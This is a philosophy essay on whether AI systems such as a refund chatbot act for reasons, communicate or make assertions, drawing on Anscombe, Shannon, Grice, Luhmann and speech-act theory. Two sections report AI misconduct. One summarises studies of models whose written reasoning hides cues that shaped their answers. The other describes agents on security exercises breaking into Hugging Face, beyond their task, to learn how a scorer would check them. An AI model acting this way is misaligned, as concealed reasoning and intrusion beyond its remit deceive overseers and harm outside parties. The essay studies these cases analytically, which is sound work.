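Anscombe also holds that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe themselves. She compares a man's shopping list with the list of a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that if the list and the basket don't match, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should change what is in the basket. A person's knowledge of her own action is like the shopper's list, because she knows what she is doing by carrying it out and not by recording it. Anscombe calls this practical knowledge.

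She also calls it "the cause of what it understands". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), she means that it is essential to the action's being the kind of action it is, not that it sets the body moving, as Davidson thought a reason does. When a man writes, walks or stands in a queue to pay his gas bill, these are parts of paying the bill because that is what he takes himself to be doing, whereas a stove burns without taking itself to be doing anything.

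### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's main example, a man moves his arm up and down, which works a pump. The pump fills the cistern of a house with poisoned water that will kill the people who live there. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* quotes the passage, in which the residents are party chiefs and their families. The chiefs control a great state and are exterminating the Jews.

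Suppose the man knows the water is poisoned and wants the people in the house dead. If asked why at each step, he could answer that he is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison them. For Anscombe, this is one action under four descriptions, and each answer gives an intention with which he does what the previous description mentions. Thompson notes that reasoning from an end to the means runs in the opposite order, so the man would have started with the poisoning and arrived at moving his arm.

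Now suppose he knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. For Anscombe, this doesn't answer the question of why he is poisoning them, so he pumps intentionally but doesn't poison them intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds instead that he poisons them intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants their deaths. Anscombe also asks whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying so, and it seems he can't. If this man normally pumped in the mornings but came back at midnight once the poison was in the water, we would doubt that he was only doing his job.

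### Asking the refund system

The refund system could produce a similar series of answers: it requested a payment to send the customer 40 pounds, sent the money to settle her complaint, and settled her complaint because the shop refunds customers whose parcels are lost. These answers have the right form because they give reasons and don't mention causes an engineer might give, such as tokens or training.

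But the system may have produced its reasons the way the detective writes his list. When the customer asks why, the software sends the whole transcript through the model again, including the courier's record and the request for payment. Anyone who read the transcript could work out a plausible reason for the refund. A different model would probably write the same answer, even though it had not issued the refund.

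A clerk asked about the case a month later might also have to look it up, so the fairer comparison is with what she knows while paying. The system's closest equivalent is any reasoning it writes out before it requests a payment. It doesn't matter much that the system can't see the money arrive. Anscombe discusses a man who directs a project without seeing it and knows what is happening because he gives the orders, although she asks how this can be knowledge if nobody carries them out.

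Zhang and Varshney argue in *Conceptualizing Agency* that a machine's explanations only simulate giving reasons. People learn to give reasons among others who can interpret and challenge them, and Zhang and Varshney think that only conscious beings can take part in this. They add that a full account of a machine's computations might not contain anything we would recognise as its reason. That is true, but a full account of a person's nerve firings might not contain the person's reason either. Their conclusion therefore depends on the claim that only conscious beings can take part in giving reasons, which they mostly assume.

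Zhang and Varshney also describe a ship's crew in a storm. A sailor may haul a rope without knowing the plan, and if someone asks him why, he can refer the question to the captain. They deny that an AI system can defer to anyone in this way. Even if it could, the comparison wouldn't quite fit the shop, because the captain knows what the crew is doing, while the manager doesn't know this refund is happening.

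Anscombe seems to allow that animals have intentions, and a cat stalking a bird can't say why it is doing so. If animals do have intentions, being able to answer "Why?" isn't necessary for having them. The system's answers support the claim that it acts intentionally only if they report something that guided the payment.

### Having a reason, giving one and acting on it

Imagine that a clerk gives her cousin a refund. The courier has lost the cousin's parcel, which is a good reason to pay, and the clerk has this reason because she has seen the record. She also gives this reason when her manager asks. But she would have paid her cousin whatever the record showed, so she didn't act for that reason.

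Philosophers now distinguish normative reasons, which favour an act, from motivating reasons, which a person acts on. Singh says Anscombe doesn't explicitly make this distinction, but he reads her as holding that a motivating reason must look like a normative one to the person who acts on it. On this reading, the reason must let the person see something worthwhile in what they are doing.

The refund system gives the courier's record, which is in its transcript, as its reason for paying, but it may have paid because the customer threatened to write a bad review. Davidson would ask which of these caused the payment. Anscombe denies that a motive is a cause, and thinks that to give a motive is to say how the person saw their action. Evidence about causes would still matter on her view. If the clerk would have paid her cousin without any record, it is hard to believe that she saw the payment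 as settling a justified complaint.

Premise 2 needs only a small revision to fit Anscombe's account. The words "comes from" can't mean "is caused by", but on Singh's reading of Anscombe, acting for a reason still requires representing that reason as making sense of what one is doing. To refund the customer for a reason, the system would need a state about the lost parcel and would have to represent the refund as a response to the loss.

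### What models leave out

The Anthropic researchers who traced the two sets of steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 also asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The model had not used that method, and had presumably learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

The model's false answer is about a method, not a reason for acting, and most people can't say how they remember that 6 and 9 make 15. But someone who doesn't know how she did something can say so, whereas the model confidently described a procedure it hadn't used.

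*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two experiments from 2023 that test reasons more directly. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model could choose an answer because of a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that justified it on other grounds. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and found that the model could still reach the right answer, in which case the written reasoning can't have determined the answer.

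In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

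These rates depend on the kind of hint. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down. Sydney Von Arx and colleagues, also in 2025, used hints too complicated to use without written reasoning, and that reasoning nearly always showed the model working through them. A model's stated reasons may therefore be most reliable when it can't reach its answer without writing them out.

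*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for the same problem without planting hints. One sign is a model giving the same answer to contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time. The refund system would do this if it answered yes to both "Was this parcel delivered?" and "Was this parcel lost?" Models trained to reason at length generally wrote reasoning that was more faithful to how they had reached the answer, but not entirely faithful.

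According to *Lie to Me* (2026), one follow-up found three reasoning models to be much more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only hints that tempt a model to agree with someone. Another found that models can appear faithful while leaving out key factors. A third suggested that the reasoning a model writes before its answer may be more faithful than the answer itself, which is normally all the customer sees.

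None of these tests shows whether a model can detect its own internal states or only infers them from the text. In 2025, Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, investigated this by planting states in models. He recorded a model's internal activity for an idea, such as writing in capital letters, added that activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the idea about 20% of the time, sometimes before it had written anything that could have given the idea away.

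Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to Anscombe's question. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also planted the idea of bread in the model's earlier internal activity, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the transcript. This is some evidence that a model can distinguish what it was about to write from what appeared in its output, though the ability is unreliable.

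In the 2026 experiments on the J-space, what the model was ready to say sometimes matched the causes of its answers more closely. For example, the model was ready to put the idea of a spider into words, and that idea also helped produce its answer about the number of legs.

### People also give the wrong reasons

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

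Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked them which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One participant mentioned liking earrings, although the woman in the photograph he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

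Concluding from the 25% figure that Claude doesn't act for reasons would be a double standard, because none of the shoppers mentioned the position of the stockings, and we don't doubt that they chose intentionally. The percentages aren't comparable, though, because shoppers have no reason to think about where the stockings are, while the hint was written in the prompt.

A cause that someone fails to mention may not have been one of their reasons. A shopper may have found the last pair of stockings smoother because it was the last. If so, its smoothness was her reason for choosing it, and its position was only a cause, like being startled. A professor's opinion, however, is a fairly good reason to pick an answer, so a model that relies on it but cites other grounds is more like the clerk who refunds her cousin.

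This defence doesn't work for the participant who said he liked earrings, since earrings can't have been his reason for choosing a woman who wore none. Speaks raises a similar problem about self-deception, where someone acts intentionally but is wrong about why. He sees no way for Anscombe's account, as he reconstructs it, to handle this. He prefers a weaker condition, taken from Kieran Setiya, that someone who acts intentionally must do at least one thing in the belief that she is doing it. The people in both experiments meet this condition, because they knew they were choosing. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" is a first step towards finding out whether a language model ever meets it.

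We ordinarily trust the reasons people give because we have so much other evidence about them. Someone who says she took an umbrella because of the rain generally leaves it at home on dry days. The shop's engineers could collect similar evidence by changing the courier's record or the customer's tone and checking whether the system's stated reasons change along with its payments. They could also imitate the trick with the photographs by adding to the transcript a payment that the model never requested, then asking the model why it made that payment. If it explained this payment as readily as the others, its explanations would be poor evidence of why it pays.

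### What the systems were trying to find out

In July 2026, hundreds of AI systems that OpenAI was running on computer security exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that some of the exercises were impossible to solve in the required way. The systems had found another way to get the right answers, but according to their recorded reasoning, they expected an automated scorer to check their method. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the systems could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

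METR used another AI model to classify the motives in the recorded reasoning of 100 systems that joined the break-in at its busiest time. The model classified 97 as expressing an interest in the scorer and 89 as expressing an interest in solutions or records of other attempts. Most systems wrote down both reasons, so the counts don't show which one they acted on. The model also picked a main motive for each system, the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30, but METR thinks these motives were often hard to tell apart. METR had no time to check the results carefully, and it noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of whichever system it was reading about.

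METR's explanation could be wrong. Perhaps the systems joined in because so many messages from other systems were about the break-in, and the reasons they wrote down had no more influence than the shoppers' remarks about stockings. METR says that the systems often had no clear idea how the break-in would help them. But written reasoning is more likely to affect what a system does in an exercise that lasts for days than in a multiple-choice question, because the system has to carry its plan forward in the text.

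Alternatively, the explanation could be a useful shorthand, like "the ball broke the window". We know roughly what the full explanation would be for the ball, but nobody can yet give one for these systems that leaves out their aims. *Agency in Humans and AI* contrasts a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to settle, with a grain of sand that the current happens to carry in a similar pattern. Only the larva's movements are best explained as organised around a task. By this standard the systems at OpenAI had aims, since they tried several quite different ways of getting past the same imagined check. But a sponge larva presumably doesn't act for reasons, so this supports only a modest version of METR's explanation.

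The systems' mistake about the scorer supports a more literal reading. The check never took place, so it can't have caused their behaviour. Something that represented the scorer as making that check must explain what they did. This could be an internal state, or just a sentence in the transcript that gets its meaning from the people who use English. METR's explanation is literally true, in the sense premise 2 requires, only if the system had a state of its own that was about the scorer.

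It wouldn't follow that the systems were conscious. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, interviewed in Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026), said such systems could be "cognitively extraordinary" without the beginnings of an inner life. He thinks agency in animals gave rise to a point of view on the world. He describes a language model as a map of how people use language, and thinks it has very little point of view. But he sees the beginnings of one in a robot that takes in a lot of information and learns from the consequences of its actions. The systems at OpenAI also received the results of their actions and changed their plans in response, so they seem closer to his robot than an ordinary chatbot is.

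To test whether the expected check made a difference, researchers could give copies of such a system the same exercises in a sealed environment and truthfully tell half the copies that the scorer looks only at the answer. If those copies submitted their answers and stopped, while the others looked for information about the scorer, it would be hard to call METR's explanation a mistake. METR couldn't try this with the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

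METR's report also contains a little evidence about acting for reasons. Many of the systems wrote that the break-in was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but nearly all of them took part. One wrote that the activity was malicious and that it should stay out, and it did. Others had written much the same reason for staying out but did not act on it, and they may not have acted for any reason.

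## Communication when the sender does not understand

A customer reads a system's message, "I have refunded you. The money will arrive by Friday," and stops worrying about her parcel. She doesn't need to know why the system paid her. It is natural to call this communication, but whether the sender did anything by communicating is a separate question.

If a courier delivers a sealed letter in which a landlord asks a tenant to leave, the landlord and the tenant have communicated. The courier helped but told the tenant nothing. *Artificial Communication?* (Esposito, 2017) describes someone who waves away a fly and an onlooker who takes the wave for a goodbye. Esposito counts this as communication, although the person waving did not mean to say goodbye.

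Engineers, biologists, philosophers and sociologists have defined communication for different purposes, and their definitions require very different things of a sender.

### Selecting a message and reproducing it

The standard engineering account comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which describes the basic problem as reproducing in one place a message selected in another. Messages often have meanings, but Shannon thought these were irrelevant to the engineer, who has to build a system that works for every message someone might select.

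Shannon's model of communication has five parts. An information source produces a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, and a channel such as a wire carries the signal. A receiver reconstructs the message for its destination, which may be a person or a thing. In telegraphy, for example, the transmitter turns letters into dots and dashes. The code saves time by using a single dot for E, the most common letter in English.

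The amount of information depends on how many messages the source could have selected. If there are N equally likely messages, selecting one produces log₂ N bits, which is 1 bit for two messages and 5 bits for 32. *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* points out that a meaningful message and pure nonsense can therefore contain the same amount of information. If a refund program always sent customers the same message promising a refund, the message would contain no information, since log₂ 1 = 0, but it would still mislead every customer who wasn't getting one.

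Shannon counts any random process that produces a sequence of symbols as a source, so a source doesn't need a mind. He made one by choosing each word according to how often it follows the previous word in English, and its output included the phrase "attack on an English writer that the character of this". A language model is the same general kind of source, but its output resembles English far more closely.

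On Shannon's account, communication takes place when the message arrives, even on a phone that nobody looks at. Shannon didn't ask whether sources act, and his theory can't answer that question, because a thermometer that transmits its readings is also a source.

### A code that nobody designed

Shannon's engineers can choose a code and build it into both ends of the line. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* traces later work on signalling back to Shannon and to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 analysed how signals with no prior meaning could acquire one. Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville illustrate Lewis's idea in *Signals that make a Difference* with a story from the American Revolution. A sexton in Boston was to hang one lantern in his church steeple if the British came by land and two if they came by sea, though the reverse code would have worked just as well. Paul Revere would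 see the lanterns from the opposite shore and warn the countryside.

The players in *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) need neither a shared language nor any idea of what they are doing, unlike Revere and the sexton, who could agree on their code in advance. In the smallest game, a coin toss puts the world in state 1 or 2. The sender observes the state and sends signal A or B. The receiver observes only the signal and makes response 1 or 2. Both win if the response matches the state. Two codes guarantee a win, and Lewis called them signalling systems. In one, A goes with state 1 and B with state 2, and the other reverses this.

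In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues let the players learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, each starting with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, each starting with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. Each player draws at random from the urn for the state or signal it has just observed, then returns the ball, adding another of the same kind only after a win.

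At first, they win half the time. Suppose that in state 2 the sender draws A and the receiver draws 2, so they win. The sender's urn for state 2 now contains two As and one B, and the receiver's urn for A contains two 2s and one 1. The next time state 2 comes up, their chance of winning is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18,

or about 61%. But in state 1 it has fallen to

(1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12,

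or about 42%, so overall they are hardly better off. However, in state 1 they are now more likely to win through B, with a chance of 1/4, than through A, with a chance of 1/6. The sender's urn for state 1 will therefore tend to fill with Bs. An accidental success with half of a code makes the other half more likely to succeed too.

Argiento and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the proportion of wins approaches 100%, so the players do not get stuck with the sender ignoring the state and the receiver ignoring the signal. They also prove that the two codes are equally likely to emerge. With more than two states, success is less reliable, because the players can settle on a code that uses the same signal for different states (Barrett 2006).

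Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes probabilities. If the players have learned the code in which A goes with state 2, signal A raises the probability of state 2 from 0.5 to 1, so it carries

log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit

of information. Before they learned anything, A left the probability at 0.5 and carried log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 bits. Even after the first win, it carried only about 0.015 bits, averaged over the two states. Learning created the rest, although neither player understood anything.

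It seems reasonable to call this communication, since the signal lets the receiver respond as if it had seen the state itself. But the signal must also be able to influence the receiver. Suppose the refund software saves a copy of each message in a log that nobody reads. The copy carries as much information as the original about whether the customer will order a replacement, but only the original can influence her. Calcott and colleagues distinguish between a signal that carries information about an act and one through which information flows to the act.

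By this standard, the refund system communicates. If half the complaints are about lost parcels and half about late ones, and the system writes "I have refunded you" only when a parcel is lost, the message carries one bit about what happened to the parcel. The system didn't have to develop a new code, because its customers and the people who wrote its training text already shared a language. But it doesn't follow that sending the message was an action, because a sender in these games is anything that sends different signals in different states, whether a person, a bacterium or a pair of urns.

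### Meaning something by a message

In "Meaning" (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished the way spots mean measles, where nobody means anything by the spots, from the way three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full. Skyrms replies that all meaning is natural, because learning and evolution produce conventions such as the bell code. Even if he is right about where codes come from, we can still ask what a person has to do to mean something by a signal.

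According to Grice, a person means something only if she intends to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief, by getting the audience to recognise that intention. He compares showing a man a photograph of his wife being too familiar with someone else with showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph may convince the man whatever he thinks the person showing it intends, and would do so even if he had found it on the floor. The drawing will convince him only if he realises that the person who drew it is trying to tell him something.

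When a clerk writes "I have refunded you", she wants the customer to believe it partly because the customer can see that she is trying to communicate it. For the system to mean the same thing, it would need intentions about what the customer believes and why. This is more than premise 2 of the four-premise argument requires, since a system could have states about parcels without having any about people's beliefs.

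Perhaps the manager, rather than the system, means the message. Someone who puts up a "Wet floor" sign means it for everyone who will walk past, without knowing who they will be. A manager who wrote a fixed message in March could likewise mean it for a customer who reads it in July. This is less plausible when a language model composes the message. The model might add that the customer may keep the parcel if it turns up, which the manager may never have thought about. In that case the sentence is clear, but nobody meant it unless the system has intentions of its own.

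Grice's conditions seem too demanding for signals in general, because bacteria also signal. Skyrms points out that signalling games can include intentions without requiring them. For example, the state the sender observes may be what she wants to communicate, and the receiver's response may be to conclude that she wanted to communicate it. Grice's account is more useful for deciding whether a sender acts, because anything that meets his conditions has produced its message with an intention and so has acted by Davidson's criterion.

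### What the receiver supplies

According to Esposito, most theories assume that successful communication leaves the sender and the receiver sharing at least part of a thought. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann rejected this. In his theory, communication combines information, utterance and understanding. The information is what the message conveys, out of everything it could have conveyed. The utterance is the act of conveying it, by somebody who could have said something else or kept quiet. The receiver contributes the understanding, which involves taking the information as something that somebody uttered.

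For Luhmann, a speech that nobody hears is not communication. But if a critic mistakes a shopping list by the poet Eugenio Montale for a poem and publishes an interpretation of it, communication has taken place, whatever Montale had in mind. Luhmann thinks communication requires people who think, but he denies that it consists of their thoughts.

He also treats action differently from Davidson. In *Soziale Systeme* (1984), he argues that people keep track of communication by attributing utterances to someone as that person's actions, and that such attribution makes something an action. If the customer replies "Thanks for the refund" and thinks she is corresponding with the shop, she treats the message she received as the shop's action.

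Luhmann's view that an event is an action only because observers attribute it to someone suits a sociologist who wants to describe how shops and customers deal with each other. But the view makes it hard to explain how people who attributed storms to angry gods were wrong, as most of us think they were. Luhmann could reply that a meteorologist is just another observer who attributes the storm differently. That doesn't help a customer whose shop blames the software for a false message, since she wants to know whether the shop is right.

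### A partner that understands nothing

*Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (Esposito, 2025) applies Luhmann's theory to ChatGPT and similar systems. Esposito says these algorithms understand nothing of what they process, but take part in communication because people use their output to produce information for themselves. She adds that her own article works the same way, because readers have no access to her thoughts and use the text to form their own. *Intelligent or Communicative?* (D'Ambrosio, 2023), a sympathetic review of her book on the subject, concludes that the Turing test was really a test of communication.

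One of her earlier examples is PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. It counted the links to a page, giving more weight to links from highly ranked pages, and ignored the page's content. The algorithm didn't need to judge the pages because people had already done so by linking to them.

In 2017, Esposito left open whether dealing with algorithms is communication. We learn the time from a watch, but we don't communicate with it, and if it surprises us we think it is broken. In communication, each side could respond in several ways and chooses based on what the other does, and both know this. A robotic toy only returns a child's own behaviour to her in a new form. A learning algorithm draws on what many other people have done, and its answer might not exist if the user hadn't asked. By 2025, Esposito wrote simply that one communicates with the algorithm.

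The evidence that some language models have inner models of their subjects makes it doubtful that they understand nothing. But her argument doesn't depend on the claim that they understand nothing. If the receiver supplies the understanding that communication requires, it doesn't matter whether the sender also understands.

Esposito can distinguish communication from observation, so her account need not count clouds and thermometers as partners in communication. A farmer who sees a dark cloud and brings in his hay has made information out of what he saw, as has anyone who reads a thermometer, but both are only observing. Rocks can inform a geologist, but communication begins when the geologist tells somebody about them, and the partner is then the geologist. The farmer doesn't think that anyone is telling him it will rain, and the cloud doesn't respond to anything he asks.

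This reply uses two tests that can give different results. One is whether the receiver thinks somebody uttered something, and the other is whether the source responds to her in ways that aren't fixed in advance. A hand-coded refund program could send a customer exactly the same message as a language model. She would take it as an utterance in both cases, although the program's responses are all fixed in advance. Esposito can answer that people also communicate through objects, as an author does through a book. On this view, the customer communicates with the shop through the hand-coded program, but when the message comes from the language model, she communicates with the system itself.

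A farmer who believes that a god sends clouds as warnings is a harder case. If mistaking a wave at a fly for a goodbye is enough for communication, his belief should be enough too. Esposito could require that the supposed sender exist, but then she would have to explain why existence matters if the sender says nothing. She might do better to accept the farmer's case as communication and treat it as a rare exception, as she does with other such mistakes.

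Another worry is that if the refund message is false, the customer will want to hold someone responsible, but nobody seems to be. Esposito writes that it makes no sense to consult the perspective of the people who supplied the data, since they couldn't know how the algorithm would use it, or to ask what the algorithm intended, since it intended nothing.

Esposito can reply that she was explaining where the information comes from, not who should answer for it. A small child can be a partner in communication without being responsible for what she says, and the customer can hold the shop responsible even if she communicated with the system. In her 2025 article, Esposito also stresses that programmers' perspectives and users' biases affect what algorithms produce, and calls for controls. Her position is consistent, but identifying the customer's communication partner does not determine who owes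 the customer the money.

### A courier, a telegraph clerk and a child

People often transmit things they don't understand. The courier doesn't know what is in the landlord's letter. A telegraph clerk may send a telegram in a language she doesn't know, and a child may recite a prayer without knowing what it means. The table shows how the four accounts apply to these cases and to the refund system.

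| | Shannon | Signalling games | Grice | Luhmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | Part of the channel | Passes on the landlord's signal | The landlord means the message | The tenant attributes it to the landlord |
| Telegraph clerk | Operates the transmitter | Turns one signal into another | The person who wrote the telegram means it | The recipient attributes it to that person |
| Child | A source, but of no information if the words are always the same | Her words carry little information about the world | Perhaps nobody present means what the words say | Listeners may take it as prayer or as a show of what she has learned |
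| Refund system | A source | Sends a signal that depends on the parcel | Nobody means it, unless the system or the manager has the right intention | The customer attributes it to the shop or to the system |

A courier acts when he delivers a letter asking a tenant to leave, but he isn't the one asking. A telegraph clerk also acts when she keys the letters on a form, but she doesn't assert or request anything by doing so. Suppose a merchant writes in Spanish to order sixty crates of oranges, and a clerk who doesn't know Spanish keys "setenta" (seventy) instead of "sesenta" (sixty). She made a mistake, because she was trying to copy the form, but neither she nor the merchant ordered seventy crates.

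For Shannon, the transmission has failed in part because the message at the destination differs from the one selected at the source. Grice would say that nobody meant seventy. For Luhmann, communication has taken place if the supplier understands the telegram as an order for seventy crates, which the supplier may well ship. So someone can receive a clear message that nobody meant, even when everyone involved is human. If the refund system has no intentions, it sends such messages routinely, whereas the telegraph clerk sends them only by accident.

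The child recites the prayer, perhaps to please her parents. Whether she also prays depends on whether praying requires understanding the words, and many believers would say that joining in is enough. But if the prayer asks for forgiveness and she doesn't know what forgiveness is, it is doubtful that she is asking for it. She resembles the refund system more than the courier does in one way, because she isn't delivering a particular person's message and her words get their meaning from how other people have used them. But she would say the same words whatever had happened that day, while the system's message depends on the courier's record.

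These cases show that a sender can act without understanding the message, but not that something that understands nothing can act, because each of these people understands what they are doing under some description. The courier knows he has a letter for this address, the telegraph clerk knows which key stands for which letter, and the child knows which line comes next. To be like them, the refund system would also have to do something intentionally, even if only under a description as minimal as "answering the customer". It would then have answered her even if it did not know what a refund is.

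## Assertion and promising: whether a machine's sentences are speech acts

If Davidson is right that people can only assert things intentionally, and the same is true of promising, then a refund system that really asserted to the customer that it had refunded her, or promised her the money by Friday, acted intentionally. So anyone who accepts the four-premise argument and thinks the system only processes data has to deny that it asserted or promised anything.

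### What someone can do with one sentence

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin distinguished several things people do when they speak. A clerk who writes to a customer, "The money will arrive by Friday", produces English words in a grammatical order, which Austin called a phatic act. She also performs a locutionary act by saying something definite, since "the money" refers to the customer's 40 pounds and "Friday" to a particular day. In writing the sentence, she may be promising or only predicting. These are illocutionary acts, which is what philosophers usually mean by "speech acts". By writing it, she may also stop the customer worrying, which is a perlocutionary act.

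Someone can use the same words to perform different illocutionary acts, or say them without performing any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Someone who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in her sleep hasn't promised anything, and someone who says "It's raining" to test a microphone in a windowless room hasn't asserted anything, even if it is raining.

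The effect on the audience doesn't show whether someone has asserted or promised something either, because a person who overhears the microphone test may fetch an umbrella. So the customer's relief isn't evidence that anyone promised her anything.

### Producing words

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, argues that language models at least perform phatic acts, and so really use language. He imagines uttering the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means "the dog barks". If he is sensitive to the first word being a noun and the second a verb, he performs a phatic act, and his words keep their Swahili meaning. He may even say something true. But if dust settled on a countertop in the same shapes, it would not form words, because Swahili grammar played no part in producing the shapes.

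Language models are very sensitive to grammar, so by this standard "refunded" in the system's message means what it usually means. Green's Swahili example shows that text can have meaning without any intention to communicate. Emily Bender and colleagues had concluded that a model's text has no meaning because the model has no such intention. Green takes no position on whether models perform locutionary or illocutionary acts. On his account, a locutionary act requires knowing what the words mean.

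This argument for meaningful output is simpler than the ones based on Kripke or Millikan, but it doesn't show that producing the words is an action. When Green utters his Swahili sentence, he is also trying to utter it. A program that corrects verb endings is sensitive to grammar too, but few people would say it is trying to do anything.

### Answering for what one says

An assertion needs more than meaningful words. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* discusses an influential view that to assert something is to commit oneself to its truth. A clerk who writes "I have refunded you" has to answer for the claim if no money comes.

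In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for being able to assert. The speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, which roughly means they are supposed to be true or informative, and those who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because the function of its outputs is just to be probable. Further training for correctness, or for keeping to a source, may give the outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think that even models trained this way can't be sanctioned.

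Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that, on this account, a speaker can be sanctioned only if people keep track of how credible it is, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. Customers can learn whether a refund system is reliable, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to how people judge it. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that chatbots have interests that a bad reputation could damage. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, to have such interests.

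They illustrate the need for this last condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their reports, yet it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it.

One might object that a dying woman who tells her son where she has hidden the money surely asserts something, although she won't live long enough for a loss of credibility to harm her. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that she is still the kind of being that people can sanction, since she has interests and cares what her son thinks. That seems a fair reply, but it makes the requirement about what a speaker is like in general rather than what she stands to lose by telling a particular lie.

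### Somewhere between a thermometer and an adult

Williams and Bayne think there is a strong case both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. People use chatbots partly because their output is often informative. A chatbot can also state facts in one reply and make up a story in the next, and users complain about falsehoods only in the first. It can usually defend a statement with reasons and withdraw it when a user shows it is wrong, as we expect of people who assert things.

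They collect four objections to this. An asserter arguably has to understand its sentences, be capable of beliefs and intentions, be able to think about what its audience believes, and stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. Butlin and Viebahn's argument is a version of the objection about norms.

Williams and Bayne's solution begins with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. It is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, because she has each of the abilities that assertion requires only in part. Williams and Bayne call her answer proto-assertion, which is related to assertion roughly as toddling is to walking, and they put chatbots' outputs in the same category. A chatbot has a different mixture of abilities, and may, for example, grasp many concepts better than she does.

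Williams and Bayne also cite evidence that models have states somewhat like beliefs and intentions. In two models, researchers found patterns of activity that tracked whether a statement was true, and shifting this activity made the models treat false statements as true. In other experiments, researchers could start or interrupt a task, such as translating into Spanish, by altering an internal state that seemed to represent the task. The self-calibrating thermometer has no such states, so Williams and Bayne needn't count it as a proto-asserter.

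Some of their evidence may be out of date. In 2024 they judged that models' ability to reason about other people's minds was "at best brittle". But they expected the verdict on chatbots to depend on such findings, so better results would just move chatbots closer to full assertion.

Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) instead explains the appearance of conversation as make-believe. Williams and Bayne compare this to children using a cardboard box as a fire engine. They object that this view leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that a chatbot is better for the game. Make-believe also seems a poor description of what the customer is doing, since she may decide not to order a replacement because of what she has read. But people can learn real facts from make-believe, so she could rely on the message and still be playing.

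Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that anyone can partly perform a speech act. For assertion, the toddler is a good answer to them. But she is clearly answering the question intentionally, whether or not she fully asserts anything. If a chatbot is only a proto-asserter because its intentions are only partly like ours, it may also be a borderline case of doing anything intentionally. The four-premise argument doesn't allow for such a case, because it treats acting as all or nothing.

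### Prayers, rain and other minds

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that language models can't have intentions about anyone's mind because they don't understand causes. He doesn't deny that they have intentions of other kinds.

He takes this from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed a formal theory of causal reasoning. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that rain was 71% more likely on days when people at the local church had held prayers for it during the month before. So

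P(rain | prayer) > P(rain).

The economists who studied the records don't think that the prayers worked. They think that long droughts there tended to end in rain, and that droughts also made people pray. To know whether praying is a good way to get rain, we would have to know whether

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain),

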